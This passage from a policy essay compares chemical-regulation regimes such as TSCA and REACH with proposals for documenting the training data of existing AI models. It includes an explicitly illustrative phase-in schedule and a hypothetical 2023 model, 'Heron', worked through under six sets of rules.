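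The stock of undocumented open models is also growing. Longpre and colleagues report that models with disclosed, available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. A law that exempts old models would therefore exempt more of them each year legislators delay it.

### One corpus, many models

Several companies can sell chemically identical toluene, so under REACH they could share one set of toxicity studies. No two developers sell identical models, so a data-sharing forum for each model would usually have one member. But developers do train models on the same corpora. Bandy and Vincent's datasheet for BookCorpus, for example, helps document every model trained on that corpus.

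Corpora are also more like old power plants than models are. An exemption probably won't keep a closed model in service for long, because customers want the newer one. But it can keep an undocumented corpus in use, because a developer can keep training new models on the same files. Under a law that places duties only on models, the question of how to treat that corpus comes up again with each release.

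In *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Leigh Dodds (2020) suggested borrowing REACH's practice of sharing studies. Companies would register their systems for well-defined uses such as facial recognition, test them by agreed methods, pool data and divide the costs. Dodds called this a thought experiment and pointed out that pooled data might include personal information that shouldn't be shared. Some applications might also have too little data in common for sharing to help.

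Sharing the documentation of a corpus avoids most of these problems because the data stays where it is. Each developer would still have to state which edition it used and how it filtered the data, since two developers using the same web archive may train their models on very different parts of it.

### Registries, and the objections to the comparison

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal for an AI registry and compares it with REACH and the US registers of drugs, medical devices and nuclear materials. Developers would register a model before releasing it and report its size, the computing power used, and the amount, type and provenance of its training data. They would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Businesses that use frontier models, the most capable ones, would have to check that those models were registered, and developers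 that failed to register would face fines based on turnover.

The proposal sets its threshold for inclusion high enough to exclude every model deployed before its publication in September 2024. This spares developers from reconstructing records, but the registry could then list a new model without listing the older model whose output it was trained on. TSCA's inventory had the opposite limitation because it initially listed only old chemicals. A registry meant to trace provenance needs at least a short entry for each widely used older model.

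*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also recommends registration. It separates rules about what a developer may do from rules about process, such as keeping documents. It argues that uncertainty about the risks can justify delaying a ban, but is a reason to require documents sooner because they reduce the uncertainty. TSCA got this backwards by requiring EPA to find evidence before ordering tests. Casper and colleagues answer the objection that paperwork is a burden by pointing out that large developers have already promised to do much of it. That answer doesn't help a university or a hobbyist with a three-year-old model, for whom the burden may be real.

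Other writers use chemicals as a warning. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that AI may cause small harms that add up slowly while AI companies hold most of the evidence, as DuPont did with PFAS. The essay also lists weaknesses in the comparison. The number of chemicals is reasonably finite, whereas new models keep appearing. A minor change to a model can alter its safety. Limits on systems that produce text also raise questions of free expression that limits on chemicals don't.

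These objections are not equally strong when applied to documentation. The point about minor changes is strong for safety tests, since a result for one model may not hold for a model derived from it. It is weaker for provenance, because further training adds data but doesn't change where the original corpus came from. The free-expression objection applies to disclosure, and xAI's lawsuit is partly based on it.

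The number of models is a smaller problem than it seems because a small share of them receives nearly all downloads. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Hugging Face hosts 2.96 million public models, but about 44,000 of them (1.5%) receive 99.2% of downloads. This smaller group is close in number to the active chemicals in the United States, and many of the models in it are probably copies or converted versions of other models.

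### An illustrative phase-in

A law could combine the parts of these systems that suit data. **The example below uses invented dates and thresholds to show how the parts would fit together.** Suppose the law takes effect on January 1, 2028.

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2028 | Everyone who trained or offers a model | Stop deleting training records |
| July 1, 2028 | Makers of models with at least 10,000 downloads a year or 1,000 monthly users | Submit a one-page inventory entry |
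| January 1, 2029 | Developers that used a corpus found in 20 or more listed models | Publish a shared file on that corpus |
| July 1, 2029 | Makers of models with 10 million downloads a year, 1 million monthly users or 1,000 derived models | Publish a full file on the model |
| July 1, 2030 | The same for 1 million downloads, 100,000 users or 100 derived models | Publish a full file on the model |
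| July 1, 2031 | The same for 100,000 downloads, 10,000 users or 10 derived models | Publish a full file on the model |

The inventory entry gives the developer, the release date, the base model if there is one, the names of known corpora and a list of surviving records. Like pre-registration under REACH, it is free and requires no research. If each of the 44,000 entries took an hour, the total would be about 25 working years. A developer that misses the inventory deadline can no longer use the later deadlines, and hosting sites and cloud companies may not continue offering its model until it publishes the full file.

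For AI models, extent of use replaces tonnage. A company that runs a closed model can count its users much as a factory counts tonnes. For open models, the regulator would count each person's downloads of a model only once a day, as Longpre and colleagues do, and would exclude known automated traffic. The number of derived models is a separate test because it measures influence that downloads of the original do not.

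The shared corpus files come first so that developers can refer to them in their full files. Each shared file describes the editions of a corpus and includes a searchable fingerprint if someone still has the text. The developers divide the cost by downloads. If 30 of them share a file that costs €90,000, a developer with 1% of the group's downloads pays €900, and one with half pays €45,000. Under an equal split, each would pay €3,000.

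A full file may contain stated gaps, but the developer has to explain when and why each record disappeared and where it looked for it. The developer can't claim a gap for records lost after January 1, 2028. If the list of sources is gone, the developer must also run a standard set of behavioural tests. One test would try to extract passages from a fixed selection of books, and another would look for personal data. The developer would report the results beside the gap, but they would not fill it, since tests can't show what permissions the developer had or produce a list of sources.

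Someone has to read the files, which was REACH's weak point. *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that the top 500 models accounted for 79.1% of downloads among the 3,000 most popular models in July 2026. At two days per file, one official would need about four and a half years to read the files for those 500 models, and a team of five could finish within a year.

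Closed models need one more rule, because companies would retire most of them before the staggered filing deadlines and never have to document them. A company that shuts down a listed model before its deadline would have three months to file whatever records it has.

### A 2023 model under six sets of rules

A small hypothetical startup released Heron, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, in June 2023. The startup trained it on 3 trillion tokens, two trillion from a public web dataset and one trillion from pages it scraped itself. An engineer deleted the list of scraped pages later in 2023. People still download Heron about 25,000 times a month, and others have published 400 models derived from it.

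The two AI laws apply to Heron as they stand. The table shows how the chemicals laws' rules would apply if legislators copied them for AI models, effective January 1, 2028, and kept the original intervals between steps.

| Rules | What the startup must do | What the makers of the 400 derived models must do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA, 1976 | Report that Heron exists | Report existing models; give 90 days' notice of new ones | Mid-2030 for the finished list, then no deadline |
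| TSCA after 2016 | Confirm that Heron is in use; run tests if ordered | The same | If the agency picks Heron at once, evaluation by the end of 2031 and a rule by the end of 2033; otherwise no date |
| REACH | Pre-register, then submit a dossier | The same, if their own volume is large enough | July 1, 2029, then January 1, 2034 for a medium volume |
| EU AI Act | Publish a summary that states the gap | Usually nothing | August 2, 2027 |
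| AB 2013 | Post a summary on twelve topics | Post their own, if they materially changed Heron and offer the result to Californians | January 1, 2026, or before release if later |
| Illustrative scheme | Keep records, enter the inventory, publish a full file with tests | Name Heron as the base; popular models do more | 2028 to 2031 |

Under the 1976 rules, the missing list would have no consequences. The agency would need to show likely harm or heavy use before it could order tests. Under the 2016 rules, the lack of information would be a reason to rank Heron as high priority, but only if the agency considered Heron. The agency could then order tests, but no order would recover the list.

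The startup would be in the hardest position under REACH. It could explain the gap in its dossier, but the usual grounds for leaving out a test, such as low exposure or data on a similar substance, don't apply to a lost list of web pages. If the agency refused the registration, the startup would have to take Heron off the European market over a record it could not recreate, even though thousands of people would still have the model.

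Heron took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations to train, just above the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. The startup must therefore publish a summary, in which it can name the public dataset and say that the list of domains is lost. A derived model would need its own summary only if its maker trained it on about a trillion more tokens, which a hobbyist could not afford. California's law covers many more of the 400 makers, but it lets the startup omit the lost list by describing its sources as "publicly available web pages".

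Under the illustrative scheme, the startup would first have to keep whatever remains, perhaps old invoices from its cloud provider and a copy of the crawler's code. It would submit its page for the inventory by July 1, 2028. The full file would be due in July 2031 based on Heron's 300,000 downloads a year, but its 400 derived models make the deadline July 1, 2030. The startup could refer to the shared file for two thirds of its training text.

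For the remaining third, it would describe the crawler, give approximate dates and report the tests. The shared file would make the tests more informative, because if Heron can reproduce a long passage that is not in the public dataset, that passage probably came from the lost scrape. Website owners could also search their server logs for visits by the startup's crawler, in response to a public call for evidence like the one REACH requires before new animal tests. Logs from 2022 will often be gone, so this would recover only part of the list.

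Suppose 380 of the derived models have fewer than 10,000 downloads a year. Their makers would only have to name Heron. Hugging Face already has a field for this, which Lambert and Brand use to track derived models. Another 17 models would need an inventory entry. By July 1, 2031, the three with more than 100,000 downloads would need full files on the data their makers added. Readers could trace all 400 models back to Heron and see the gap in its documentation, which neither AI law now makes possible.

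### Small developers, abandoned models and new entrants

Tonnage under REACH roughly tracks revenue, since a company that makes more of a chemical usually sells more of it. Downloads don't track revenue in this way, so a graduate student can give away a model that becomes popular and then have to file a long report without having earned anything. Thresholds based on use therefore need an adjustment for income. For example, noncommercial makers could file a shorter form while the companies that profit from hosting or serving the model pay for the tests. A flat exemption for small developers would be simpler, but it would leave some of the most widely copied models out of the record.

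Abandoned models have no one to file for them. If Heron's startup had dissolved in 2025, neither the AI Act nor AB 2013 would have clearly made anyone else responsible for filing. A rule like REACH's, which passes the duty to keep records to a liquidator or successor, would help if it applied before the servers were wiped. For models whose makers are already gone, the hosting site could create the inventory entry and mark the maker as missing. A company that built a product on such a model and passed the threshold for users would then have to sponsor a file or switch to another base model.

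If nobody did so, hosting sites could stop promoting the model for new products but keep it available for research. Trišović points out that researchers can run archived open weights indefinitely, which they can't do with closed models. Deleting every orphaned model would end that access and destroy the only evidence left about what those models were trained on.

New entrants are at a disadvantage whenever a law requires less of older rivals. A developer that releases its first model in 2028 would need complete records from the start, while an established company could sell a model with several gaps in its records that the law excuses. The staggered deadlines limit this advantage, but companies could prolong it by updating an old model instead of releasing a new one. To prevent this, the scheme would need to stop treating a model as old once its maker trains it substantially further. The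 Commission's guidelines do not do this.

Shared files could help new developers if access is cheap. REACH's 12-year wait before others may use a study for free would be far too long for AI. If corpus files were public from the first day, a newcomer could choose a well-documented dataset before spending money on training. Established developers would complain that they had paid for a competitor's paperwork, but a small fee for commercial use during the first two years would address much of that complaint.
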